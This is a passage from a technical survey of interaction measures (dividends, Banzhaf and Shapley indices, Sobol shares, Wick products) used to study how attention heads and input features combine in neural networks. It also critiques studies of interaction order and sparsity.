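where x₁ and x₂ stand for the levels of the two factors. The coefficients depend on which numbers we assign to the levels. Treatment coding, also called dummy coding, uses 0 for a baseline level and 1 for the other level. If the baseline is "ablated", every term with an ablated member vanishes, so the coefficients are the Harsanyi dividends. Contrast coding, also called effect coding, uses +1 for kept and −1 for ablated.

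| Coefficient | Treatment coding, baseline fully ablated | Treatment coding, baseline intact | Contrast coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3.68 | 0 | −2.47 |
| Circuit | +2.24 | −4.75 | +1.75 |
| Other heads | −1.07 | −1.44 | +0.09 |
| Interaction | +2.51 | +2.51 | +0.63 |

All three sets of coefficients reproduce the four measurements exactly, but they give different effects for the other heads. These heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.07 when the circuit is ablated. Contrast coding averages the two effects, which nearly cancel, so the other heads look almost irrelevant.

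Like Gong and colleagues, Vaidvanathan and colleagues use treatment coding with the intact model as the baseline. They score damage rather than v, so their interaction is −2.52 (the last digit differs because of rounding).

In a factorial experiment, the main effect of a head is the average of v over all runs that keep the head, minus the average over all runs that ablate it. This is the head's Banzhaf value and twice its contrast coefficient. Contrast coefficients are Fourier coefficients without the alternating sign, so a pair's contrast coefficient is a quarter of its Banzhaf interaction index. Duke Global Health Institute's *Dummy and Effect Coding in the Analysis of Factorial Designs* (2020) describes this coefficient as half of the interaction, but the guide's estimates, 0.0081 for the coefficient and 0.0322 for the interaction, differ by a factor of four.

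The codings differ further when there is a third factor. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Coding schemes for categorical variables in regression* explains that a pair term in treatment coding is the interaction at only one level of the third factor. In the three-head OR game, treatment coding therefore gives a pair its dividend of −1, while contrast coding reflects the average interaction over both levels of the third head, which is −1/2.

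In its guide to factorial experiments, Duke Global Health Institute prefers contrast coding. If every combination has the same number of runs, the columns of +1s and −1s are orthogonal, so dropping one term from the equation doesn't change the other estimates. The institute also credits contrast coding with more power to detect interactions, but in the guide's two-factor example the test statistic for the interaction is 0.36 under both codings. The extra precision comes from averaging over other factors, and a two-factor experiment has no others to average over. With eight heads, a pair's contrast estimate averages over the 64 on/off settings of the other six heads, so its variance is 1/64 that of the pair's dividend if the measurement errors are independent.

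### Functional ANOVA and shares of variance

Wassily Hoeffding published a more general decomposition in 1948, in which a factor can take any number of values. Statisticians call it functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance. For a function f of random inputs, the effects are

f_∅ = E[f]

f_i(xᵢ) = E[f | xᵢ] − f_∅

f_ij(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − f_i(xᵢ) − f_j(xⱼ) − f_∅

and so on for larger groups. As with dividends, each step subtracts the effects of all smaller groups, but here it starts from a conditional mean.

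If the inputs are independent, every effect except the constant averages to zero over each of its own inputs. Any two different groups differ in at least one input, and averaging over that input first makes the product of their effects zero. The effects are therefore orthogonal, and their variances add up to the variance of f. Ilya Sobol built his sensitivity indices on this result:

S_T = Var(f_T) / Var(f)

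The total Sobol index of an input is the sum of the shares of all groups that contain it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses total indices to rank internal concepts in vision models. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) draws on Art Owen's link between Sobol indices and the Shapley value, which splits each group's share equally among its members. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) decomposes a language model's internal representations in the same way, but its factors are task inputs rather than components.

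For ablation, let xᵢ be 1 if head i is kept and 0 if it is ablated, and keep each head independently with probability p. Then

f_T = I_p(T) · Π (xᵢ − p), over all i in T

Var(f_T) = [p(1 − p)]ᵗ · I_p(T)²

where I_p(T) is the weighted Banzhaf interaction index. Squaring the index removes its sign. In the two-head games with p = 1/2, each head accounts for a third of the variance and the pair accounts for the remaining third, both in AND and in OR. A Sobol index therefore cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy.

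The shares also depend heavily on p. At p = 0.95, the pair's share is 2.6% in the AND game and 90% in the OR game, although its discrete derivative has magnitude 1 in both. Most failures in the AND game come from losing only one head, while a failure in the OR game always requires losing both.

With equal weight on the four cells of the IOI table, the circuit accounts for 88% of the variance, the interaction for 11%, and the other heads for 0.2%. The other heads' total index is about 12%, which at least shows that they matter in combination with the circuit.

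Other measures lose the sign too. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) divides the absolute interaction between an attention head and an MLP by the sum of their absolute single-ablation effects. This ratio is 1/2 for a perfect AND gate and undefined for a perfect OR gate, where both single-ablation effects are zero.

### Three heads in four runs

A full factorial design quickly requires too many runs as components are added, so researchers often run only a fraction of it. In a half-fraction for three heads, we choose the levels of heads 1 and 2 freely and set the level of head 3 to their product. The last column of the table shows a game in which heads 2 and 3 form an AND gate and head 1 has no effect.

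| Run | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Three-head AND | Three-head OR | Head 1 idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | + | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | + | − | − | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | − | + | − | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | + | + | + | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated main effect of head 1 | | | | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| True main effect of head 1 | | | | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The estimate is the average of runs 2 and 4 minus the average of runs 1 and 3. It is wrong in all three games because multiplying the columns of heads 2 and 3 gives −, +, −, +, which is the column of head 1. The estimate is therefore the main effect of head 1 plus half the Banzhaf interaction of heads 2 and 3. In the last game, the idle head's estimated effect is 0 + 1/2. In the OR game, the two parts are 1/4 and −1/4, which cancel, so the estimated effect is zero for all three heads.

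Statisticians call two effects aliases if a design cannot separate them. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, derives all the aliases from the relation I = 123, where I is a column of +1s and 123 is the product of columns 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying both sides by column 1 gives 1 = 23, since any column times itself is I. Similarly, 2 = 13 and 3 = 12.

We can remove the aliasing by running the other four combinations, which *Generators and defining relationships* obtains by flipping the sign of the third column. In that half, the interaction enters with a minus sign, so the estimate for head 1 becomes 0 in the AND game and 1/2 in the OR game. Averaging the two halves gives the correct value of 1/4 in both games.

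### When is a fractional design safe?

NIST considers a half-fraction acceptable if the interactions are small compared with the main effects they alias, an assumption called sparsity of effects. AND and OR gates violate this assumption because their interactions are as large as their main effects. For a gate of n heads, every contrast coefficient except the constant has magnitude 1/2ⁿ. The IOI circuit contains both AND and OR arrangements, so assuming sparsity there would be risky.

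Running a larger fraction of the combinations separates more of the effects. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) ran eight of the 16 combinations of four parts of a coding agent's adapter, setting the fourth factor to the product of the other three. Main effects are then aliased only with three-way interactions, but each pairwise interaction is still aliased with the interaction between the other two factors, so the design can show that some pairs interact but not which ones. With five heads, 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to separate all the pairwise interactions from one another if three-way interactions are small.

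Sparsity can also be tested. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) recommends fitting an additive model to one set of group ablations, using it to predict another set, and adding pair terms only if the error exceeds the noise and the pair terms reproducibly reduce it. For refusal responses in Qwen-2.5-7B, a calibrated additive model explained 98.3% of the held-out variance, and pair terms gave no detectable improvement. The IOI task did need interactions, and the most useful of the three pairs of groups tested was the name movers with the negative name movers. Such a test justifies a design with few ablations better than assuming sparsity does, but it covers only the kinds of ablation in the held-out set.

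### Resample ablation and Wick products

The designs above treat "ablated" as a single level. In resample ablation, the replacement depends on which other input, the donor, supplies it. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, define an interaction for this case. For two components with current activations x and y, it is

ω(x, y) = f(x, y) − E_X[f(X, y)] − E_Y[f(x, Y)] + 2E_sep[f] − E_joint[f]

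The second and third terms are the average outputs after resampling x alone and y alone, respectively. E_joint is the average output when both replacements come from the same donor, and E_sep is the average when they come from separate donors. If the activations are independent, E_joint and E_sep are equal, and ω is the functional ANOVA interaction.

For f(x, y) = xy, the formula becomes

ω(x, y) = (x − E[X])(y − E[Y]) − Cov(X, Y)

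which mathematicians call the Wick product. Suppose each activation is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that f is an AND gate. If the activations are independent, the interaction at x = y = 1 is 1/2 · 1/2 − 0 = 1/4. If they are always equal, the covariance is 1/4 and the interaction is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. The output of 1 then consists of an average of 1/2 and a contribution of 1/4 from each activation. Seeing both activations at 1 is unsurprising when they always match, so ω treats their combination as expected. It measures how unusual a combination is as well as what the function does with it.

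MacLeod and colleagues also define an average version, the generalized covariance:

K_f(X, Y) = E_joint[f] − E_sep[f]

For the product, K_f is the ordinary covariance. In the example, it is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 when the activations always match and 0 when they are independent, even though f is an AND gate in both cases. It is also 0 for any additive function, however strongly the activations correlate. K_f therefore detects an interaction only if the function is non-additive and the activations are dependent. With more components, K_f has one term for each way of dividing them into groups that share a donor, which gives 5 terms for three components and 15 for four.

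### Correlated activations

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that functional ANOVA effects and dividends come from the same transform. If v(S) is the model's output with the features in S fixed at their values for one input, averaged over the other features, then the dividend of S is its functional ANOVA effect at that input.

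Missing features can be filled in three ways. The baseline version uses fixed values, as zero and mean ablation do for components. The marginal version draws values without regard to the kept features, as resample ablation with random donors does. The conditional version draws only values that fit the kept features. For a linear model, the marginal version gives the same effects as a baseline at the mean, so mean and resample ablation can disagree only if the rest of the network is nonlinear.

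The conditional version can create interactions that the function doesn't have. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the activations of two heads and are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9.

| | Each head | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal effect at x₁ = x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional effect at x₁ = x₂ = 1 | 1.9 | −1.8 | 2 |
| Variance of the conditional effect, relative to Var(f) | 95% | 81% | 271% |
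| Covariance of the conditional effect with f, relative to Var(f) | 95% | −90% | 100% |

Each head's activation nearly determines the other's, so each head gets credit for both, and a negative pair effect removes the double counting. The effects are no longer orthogonal, and their variance shares add up to far more than 100%. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the covariances in the last row as the best existing alternative. These add up to 100% again, but the pair's negative score comes entirely from the correlation between the activations.

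Fumagalli and colleagues show the same distortion in a game where v(S) is the variance that the features in S explain. With independent features, every dividend in this game is a variance and cannot be negative, even for an OR gate. In a model of California house prices, they found a negative interaction between latitude and longitude, which they interpret as redundancy. A negative score in this game can come only from correlated effects, so it does not show that either feature could replace the other, as OR heads can.

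In an ablation experiment, the researcher chooses which heads to ablate and can make each choice independently of the others. Functional ANOVA over these choices is then exact, even when the activations are strongly correlated. But the replacement activations may still combine with the rest of the network in ways that never occur in normal use.

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) try to limit this problem by choosing similar donors. They replace the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last token and estimate the layer's total Sobol index as the mean squared change in the logit difference, divided by twice the variance of the logit difference. Their error bound has one term for imperfect swaps and one for dependence between activations. Since a true Sobol index cannot exceed 1, they treat a larger estimate as a warning, but an estimate below 1 does not prove that the swap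 was realistic.

On factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first MLP ranked first of 24 layers under swapping but ninth under zero ablation. Its swap index was 2.31 times its zero-ablation index. The swap index also varied with the donor prompt. It was 0.214 when the donor prompt had a different subject and a different relation, such as citizenship, 0.172 when it had the same subject, and 0.081 when it had the same relation.

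## Interaction order and what networks learn

Interaction indices average over contexts, which hides how an interaction changes from one context to another. Some researchers use these changes to study which kinds of interaction a network learns. The players in this work are nearly always input features, such as words or image patches. Most of the results come from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

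### Two meanings of order

The order of a group is the number of players in it. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) instead measures the interaction between two players in contexts of different sizes, and calls the context size the order. In that paper, a "high-order interaction" is one between two players when most of the other players are present.

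For a context size s, their multi-order interaction is the pair's mean discrete derivative over all contexts with exactly s players:

I⁽ˢ⁾(i, j) = Σ Δᵢⱼ(S) / C(n − 2, s), over all contexts S with s players

The Shapley interaction index is the plain average of I⁽ˢ⁾ over the n − 1 possible sizes. Four-head games show what the average hides:

| Score of heads 1 and 2 | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | Shapley interaction index |
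|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of all four heads | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1/3 |
| OR of all four heads | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| At least two of the four heads | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND of heads 1 and 2, others idle | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Deng and colleagues also use these scores to decompose the output. The total effect v(N) − v(∅) is the sum of each player's contribution to the empty model plus every I⁽ˢ⁾(i, j), weighted by 2(n − 1 − s)/[n(n − 1)]. These are the weights of the Shapley–Taylor index at k = 2, so interactions in the largest contexts receive the least weight.

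Dividends connect context size with group size:

I⁽ˢ⁾(i, j) = Σ m(U) · C(s, u − 2) / C(n − 2, u − 2), over all U that contain i and j and have u ≤ s + 2 players

With ten players, a dividend of order 6 has weight 1/70 in the pair's score at context size s = 4, 15/70 at s = 6 and 1 at s = 8. A dividend of order 2 has weight 1 at every context size. A strong interaction in large contexts can therefore come from a large group or from a simple two-player gate.

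### The representation bottleneck

Deng and colleagues measured multi-order interactions in image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets) and in small networks for tabular data. They split each image into 16 × 16 patches, replaced masked patches with the average pixel value, and used the log-odds of the correct class as v. For each of 50 images, they sampled 200 pairs of nearby patches and 100 contexts of each size per pair. They took the absolute value of I⁽ˢ⁾ for each pair and averaged it over pairs and images.

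The result was a U-shaped curve, with pairs interacting strongly when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the players were present and weakly when about half were. The authors called this a representation bottleneck. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same shape in vision transformers, point-cloud networks and four language models, including BERT. The curve appeared early in training, for example by epoch 10, and persisted.

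Their explanation concerns gradients, the signals that update a network's parameters. The gradient of I⁽ˢ⁾ is an average over C(n − 2, s) contexts. If gradients from different contexts are independent and have mean zero, they largely cancel when there are many contexts. The learning signal is then proportional to

(n − 1 − s) / √C(n − 2, s)

With ten players, the signal at s = 4 is 7% of the signal at s = 0, and the signal at s = 8 is 11%. With 256 patches, the signal near the midpoint is about 10⁻³⁸ of the signal at s = 0, which would make interactions there undetectable. Both papers replace n with a smaller number to match the measured curves, so the good fit is weak evidence for the explanation. They justify the smaller number by redundancy in the network's internal representation.

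Cancellation may also affect the measurement. A pair whose derivative is +1 in half of the middle-sized contexts and −1 in the other half scores zero, because the averaging comes before the absolute value. Only one context has size 0 and only one has size n − 2, so nothing can cancel at the ends. If the derivatives were pure noise, averaging 100 contexts would make the middle of the curve a tenth as high as the ends. The dip shows that pairs have no consistent interaction in middle-sized contexts, but they may still interact strongly in individual contexts. Averaging the absolute derivatives would show whether they do.

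### Training networks to prefer certain context sizes

Deng and colleagues also designed two training losses to change the curve. They draw a random coalition S₂ containing a fraction r₂ of the players, and a smaller coalition S₁ inside it containing a fraction r₁. They then compute the average of

v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁)

The rescaling cancels the players' separate contributions, leaving a constant plus pair interactions in contexts smaller than r₂n, with the most weight near r₁n. One loss strengthens those interactions by training the network to classify from this quantity alone, and the other weakens them by making the resulting class probabilities as uniform as possible.

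The table shows AlexNet results on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and the accuracy of an eight-layer network on census data after an adversarial attack, which alters inputs to cause errors. The loss gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

| Favoured contexts | Accuracy | Training loss | Loss gap | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.97% | 0.093 | 0.384 | 44.65% |
| Middle | 86.65% | – | – | 18.10% |
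| No preference | 88.52% | 0.004 | 0.580 | 39.33% |
| Large | 88.68% | 0.004 | 0.761 | 2.02% |

The network that favours middle-sized contexts loses less than two points of accuracy, so the bottleneck is a tendency of ordinary training rather than a limit on what networks can learn.

Deng and colleagues (2025) conclude that small-context interactions generalize better. The small-context network has the smallest loss gap, but it also fits the training data less closely, which usually reduces the gap anyway. Comparing the large-context network with the ordinary one is more informative because their training losses are equal. The large-context network has a clearly larger loss gap, although its accuracy is slightly higher. The evidence on adversarial attacks is stronger, since the small-context networks were the most robust and the large-context networks the least robust in all four combinations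 of network and dataset.

### Do trained networks have few sizeable dividends?

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tried to prove that trained networks have few sizeable dividends. Let ū(k) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all coalitions of k players. The proof assumes that

- no group of more than M players has a dividend, for some M below n;
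- ū(k) never falls as k increases;
- ū(k′) ≥ (k′/k)ᵖ · ū(k) whenever k′ ≤ k, for some constant p, so masking does not make the output collapse.

Each ū(k) is a weighted sum of the total dividends at each order, so restricting how ū grows also restricts those totals. If positive and negative dividends of the same order do not largely cancel, a small total means that only a few dividends can exceed a given threshold.

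The researchers tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, treating ten words in each sentence as players. They counted the dividends that were larger than 5% of the largest dividend. The value of p was about 0.9 to 1.5.

| Model | Sentences where ū never falls | Average count, out of 1,024 | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.87% | 28.7 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.52% | 50.5 | 293 |
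| Aquila-7B | 87.46% | 30.1 | 184 |

Sentences that broke the second condition had a higher number of sizeable dividends, with averages from 43 to 80, but still far below 1,024. The counts varied a lot between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52, almost twice the mean. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) used the same 5% threshold and found about 20 to 80 sizeable dividends per input in other networks.

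The measurements are better evidence for sparsity than the proof is. Suppose a classifier recognises sky if at least one of nine patches is blue, and a tenth patch is irrelevant. This game satisfies all three conditions with M = 9, the value in the experiments, yet 511 of its 1,024 dividends have magnitude 1. The theorem still holds, but its bound, which also depends on quantities measured in the network, is too loose here to be useful. Ren and colleagues list large OR relations as an exception, along with parity, periodic functions and random noise. Adding OR terms to the description makes the sky example sparse.

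Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) keep the second condition and add a smoothness condition, which requires ū(s + 2) − 2ū(s + 1) + ū(s) to be at most a constant divided by n. This difference equals the average of I⁽ˢ⁾ over all pairs, so the condition restricts interactions directly and does not explain why they are small.

They also tested whether the same AND and OR terms recur across inputs. For a ResNet-50 that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, the 100 most frequent terms covered 83.0% of the sizeable terms in an average image. For a network that classifies 3D models of motorbikes, the figure was 68.7%. With nine players there are about 1,000 possible terms, so a random selection of 100 would cover about 10%. The much higher coverage in both networks is good evidence that the terms reflect regularities in how the network responds to a category.

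### Order during training

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) tracked group order during training. An untrained network has mostly middle-order interactions. In the first phase of training, middle-order and high-order interactions shrink and low-order ones grow. In the second phase, the network gradually learns interactions of higher order. This phase begins at about the time the gap between test and training loss starts to widen, the usual sign of overfitting.

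In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported the pattern in AlexNet, VGG, BERT and a point-cloud network across six datasets. They used ten patches per image as players. At each order, they summed the absolute values of all interactions above 3% of the average total effect.

Pure noise would also produce the initial shape. If the outputs are independent and random, the typical size of a dividend of order k is proportional to 2^(k/2). Ten players form C(10, k) groups of size k, so the summed size of the dividends at order k is proportional to C(10, k) · 2^(k/2). This sum peaks at order 6, where it is more than 100 times the sum at order 1.

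To explain the second phase, Ren and colleagues treat training as a regression towards the interactions of the finished network. They assume that noise disturbs each interaction, with variance 2ᵏσ² at order k, and that σ² falls as training proceeds. The noise acts as a penalty on the square of each interaction's weight, and the penalty doubles with each order. The penalty on an interaction among eight players is therefore 64 times that on an equally strong one between two players. As σ² falls, the penalty weakens and the network can learn interactions of higher order.

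The predicted distributions match the measured ones closely, but the researchers chose σ² at each epoch to give the best match and took the target interactions from the trained network. The model therefore explains why orders could rise in this sequence, but it does not predict when the rise begins or explain why the noise falls.

Later papers from this research programme support the link with overfitting. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) finds that interaction strength decays with order while the loss gap is near zero, and that order rises once the gap opens. For a more direct test, Zhang, Ren and Lou trained a second network of the same architecture on the test set, and called an interaction generalizable if it was sizeable in both networks. More than 70% of the interaction effect was generalizable at order 1, compared with 32.75% at order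 6. Some of this decline may be a measurement effect, because output noise affects high-order interactions more and makes them less likely to match across two networks.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) compares language models and reports that advanced models tend to share interactions. Weaker models have more interactions of their own, and these largely offset each other.

### Why transformers favour low-degree functions

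Theoretical work on transformers gives independent reasons to expect a bias towards simple functions. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) studies sensitivity, the average number of input positions where changing the symbol changes the output. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity because every change flips the output. A transformer can compute parity, but Hahn and Rofin prove that the parameter settings for highly sensitive functions are isolated. On long inputs, a tiny change to the parameters usually produces a function with much lower sensitivity. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues found that lower sensitivity is also associated with better robustness and with solutions that tolerate small parameter changes.

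For a function with outputs +1 and −1, average sensitivity equals the sum of |T| · F(T)² over all groups T, where F(T) is the parity coefficient. A function with low average sensitivity therefore has little weight on high-order parity terms, but it can still have high-order dividends. For example, an AND gate on ten inputs has a dividend of order 10, but its average sensitivity is 10/512, or about 0.02, because its output is almost always "off". Hahn and Rofin's theory therefore doesn't directly predict the low-order dividends that Zhang's group reports.

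Butler and colleagues draw on work by Abbe and colleagues on how networks learn high-order terms through lower-order ones. The standard example is a "staircase" function such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term multiplies the previous one by a new variable. A network that has learned x₁ can build on it to learn x₁x₂, and then x₁x₂x₃. If the function is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the network has no lower-order terms to build on.

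Butler and colleagues looked for this structure in trained models. They took the largest parity coefficients for inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They then removed one player at a time from each coefficient's group and checked whether the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, this was true for more than 80% of the smaller groups. They also needed only about 200 coefficients to reproduce the outputs as accurately as a much longer description did. This result supports sparsity and comes from a different research group using a different method.

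However, the 80% figure is weak evidence of how the models learned. In an AND gate, the parity coefficients of all subgroups of players have the same magnitude, so the test would find a perfect hierarchy even though the gate has only one nonzero dividend. Tracking the coefficients during training would be a better test of the staircase account.

### Masking and the fitted AND-OR split

The order of an interaction also depends on what replaces the masked inputs. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) analyses the three-way XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. If random values replace masked inputs, the expected output stays at 1/2 until all three inputs are present. Replacing them with zeros gives very different results for the input (1, 1, 1):

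| | Random replacement | Replacement with 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output with 0, 1, 2 and 3 inputs kept | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Dividend of each single input | 0 | +1 |
| Dividend of each pair | 0 | −2 |
| Dividend of the triple | +1/2 | +4 |
| Pair interaction at s = 0 and s = 1 | 0, +1/2 | −2, +2 |

The same function has one interaction under random replacement and seven under replacement with zeros. A claim that a network mostly uses low-order interactions therefore holds only for a particular way of masking. Zhang's group has also used sparsity as a criterion for choosing replacement values. If a study chose its values this way, the sparsity it measured would partly reflect that choice.

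The fitted AND-OR split raises a similar problem. The two-phase experiments and the 2026 sparsity counts both rely on this split, which is fitted to produce few large terms.

Ren and colleagues describe another adjustment for noise that lets the fit shift each measured output by up to 2% of the total effect. An ordinary dividend of order 6 combines 64 outputs, so these shifts could change it by up to 128% of the total effect. Noise does inflate measured high-order interactions, so some correction is reasonable, but this one could also remove genuine ones. The ordinary dividends that Ren, Gao and colleagues counted in 2023 are safer evidence of sparsity because their definition involves no fitted split.

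### What carries over to heads

Input-level results describe how a whole network responds to its input, and Zhang, Ren and Lou attribute their interactions to the entire network rather than to particular neurons. The order of interactions among inputs can differ completely from the order among heads. A single head that detects a ten-word phrase can produce an input dividend of order 10 but only a first-order dividend among heads. Ten interchangeable heads that detect the same word can produce one first-order input dividend and 1,023 nonzero dividends among heads.

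The conditions behind the sparsity proof are also less plausible for heads than for words. Training data often includes short or incomplete text, so a model's output may well degrade gradually as words are removed. Ordinary training rarely removes heads. If a task fails completely once a quarter of the heads are gone, ū is zero for all coalitions with three quarters of the heads or fewer, and the third condition fails for every value of p.

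The multi-order interaction can be computed for any kind of player. For two heads, measuring it at several context sizes serves the same purpose as varying the keep probability p.

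## Carrying the indices from inputs to components

Interaction indices were first used in machine learning to explain single predictions, with input features as players. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) computed the Shapley interaction index for models built from decision trees and called the results SHAP interaction values. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes them as the first explanations of interactions in individual predictions that do more than list decision paths. They take little compute for trees, because each feature needs only two runs of a fast Shapley algorithm, one with the feature always present and one with it always absent.

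One of their example trees predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The average prediction is 20, and it rises to 40 once we know that a patient has one of the symptoms. The interaction is therefore 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, even though the tree is a pure AND gate. It would be 80 if a missing feature meant that the symptom was absent rather than unknown. Mean and zero ablation of attention heads can give different interactions for the same reason.

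Neural networks lack the tree shortcut, so *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) uses gradients. It builds on integrated gradients, which scores a feature by adding up the output's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. The paper's method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients to those scores to measure how one feature changes another's score. A transformer correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as positive, with a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network classified it as negative, with negative interactions such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

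*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) criticizes Shapley–Taylor for giving "bad" and "awful" a positive interaction score even though both words are negative. Suppose each word alone lowers a sentiment score by 2 and the two together lower it by 3. The discrete derivative is then −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, because adding the second word lowers the score by only 1 more. The paper's method, Archipelago, reports the joint effect of −3 and uses the derivative only to detect interactions.

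Archipelago saves computation by testing each pair in only two contexts, with all other features present and with all of them at baseline, and averaging the squared derivatives. Squaring prevents cancellation, so the method detects the interaction in a three-player majority game, where the Shapley index is 0. Archipelago also assumes that interactions needing a mixture of present and absent features are unlikely, which is less safe for attention heads. If three interchangeable heads all depend on one upstream head, any two of them have a derivative of 0 in both contexts, because their redundancy appears only when the upstream head is present and the third interchangeable head is absent.

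### A study of words and speech sounds

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, asked whether inputs that belong together linguistically also interact more strongly. They tested GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in a masked one, on sentences cut to 20 tokens. With tokens as the players, they estimated a Shapley–Taylor score for every dimension of the output, then divided the norm of the resulting vector by the norm of the unablated output. Norms are never negative, so these scores cannot separate synergy from redundancy.

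In both models, interactions weakened as the two tokens moved apart and as the pair moved away from the predicted token. The researchers therefore looked for an effect of syntax only among pairs that matched on both distances. They measured syntactic distance as the number of links between two words in a grammatical tree. In GPT-2, every significant correlation between syntactic distance and interaction was negative, so grammatically close words interacted more, but in BERT the correlations had mixed signs.

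Singhvi and colleagues call the GPT-2 correlation strong, but the values they report are only about −0.05 to −0.09. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, cut sentences at 50 tokens and reached the opposite conclusion, that the correlation is strong in BERT but not in GPT-2. The syntax result is therefore weak evidence about either kind of model.

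The result on idioms is more convincing. In both models, tokens in the same multiword expression interacted more than the average pair. The interaction was strongest in expressions such as "close call", where the words change their meaning, and weaker in ones such as "near miss", where they keep it. Words in both kinds of expression tend to occur together, so co-occurrence alone does not explain the difference.

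For speech, the researchers used wav2vec 2.0 on about 20 minutes of recordings and ablated sounds by replacing them with silence. Neighbouring sounds interacted more when they were a consonant and a vowel than when they were two consonants. This fits phonetics, since the surrounding consonants shape how a vowel sounds. Consonants spoken with a more open mouth also tended to interact more with their neighbours.

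### Choosing the players inside a network

The tokens of a sentence are obvious players, but a network has no single natural list of parts. Even "attention head" is ambiguous in recent models. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) notes that Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 query heads in each layer but only 4 key-value heads, so each group of seven query heads shares keys and values. Ablating one query head's output leaves the other six working, but ablating a key-value head affects all seven at once, so the results contain no information about interactions among them.

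Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features are finer units, but there are far more of them. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so researchers have to select candidates first. To ablate a feature, they subtract its direction from the activation. Because an autoencoder reconstructs activations only approximately, they must also decide whether to keep the reconstruction error.

An edge is a connection from one component's output to one later component's input. Cutting an edge from a head stops the head from influencing that later component but leaves its effect on all others. Edges are therefore more precise units than heads, but GPT-2 small has 9,504 edges between heads in different layers, even before we separate the query, key and value inputs.

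### A series connection looks like an AND gate

Removing "not" from a sentence leaves the word "bad" unchanged, but removing an early head changes the input of every later head that reads from it. Suppose head A writes a signal, head B copies it to the output, and neither does anything else. The model succeeds only when both work, so this is an AND game with a discrete derivative of +1. But B only passes on what A wrote, whereas a real conjunction would combine two pieces of information.

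Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this sign in all 36 pairs they tested between S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit and the heads that feed them. Ablating both heads of a pair did less damage than the total from ablating each head alone.

Such a shortfall does not establish redundancy in the sense of an OR gate. Two parts in series also produce one, because removing either already breaks the chain, even though neither can replace the other. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and selected MLP neurons in medical language models, first separately and then together. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect fell short of the sum of the separate effects by 1.806, or about 24%, and the paper interprets this as redundancy.

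The result also depends on whether later components can respond to the ablation. A total effect includes all their responses. For a held-fixed effect, the researcher freezes later components at their outputs from the intact run, unless they are also ablated.

| Value of the A–B chain | B recomputes | B held fixed unless ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads kept | 1 | 1 |
| A ablated | 0 | 1 |
| B ablated | 0 | 0 |
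| Both ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Discrete derivative | +1 | 0 |

Holding B fixed eliminates the interaction because B's output still carries A's signal after A is removed. It also prevents backup heads from responding to the loss of a name mover. If the researcher freezes everything downstream, the heads' outputs add up in the residual stream, and only the final normalization and the metric can make them interact. Held-fixed effects therefore help identify which heads write the answer directly, but studying how heads depend on each other requires total effects.

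### Normalization couples unrelated heads

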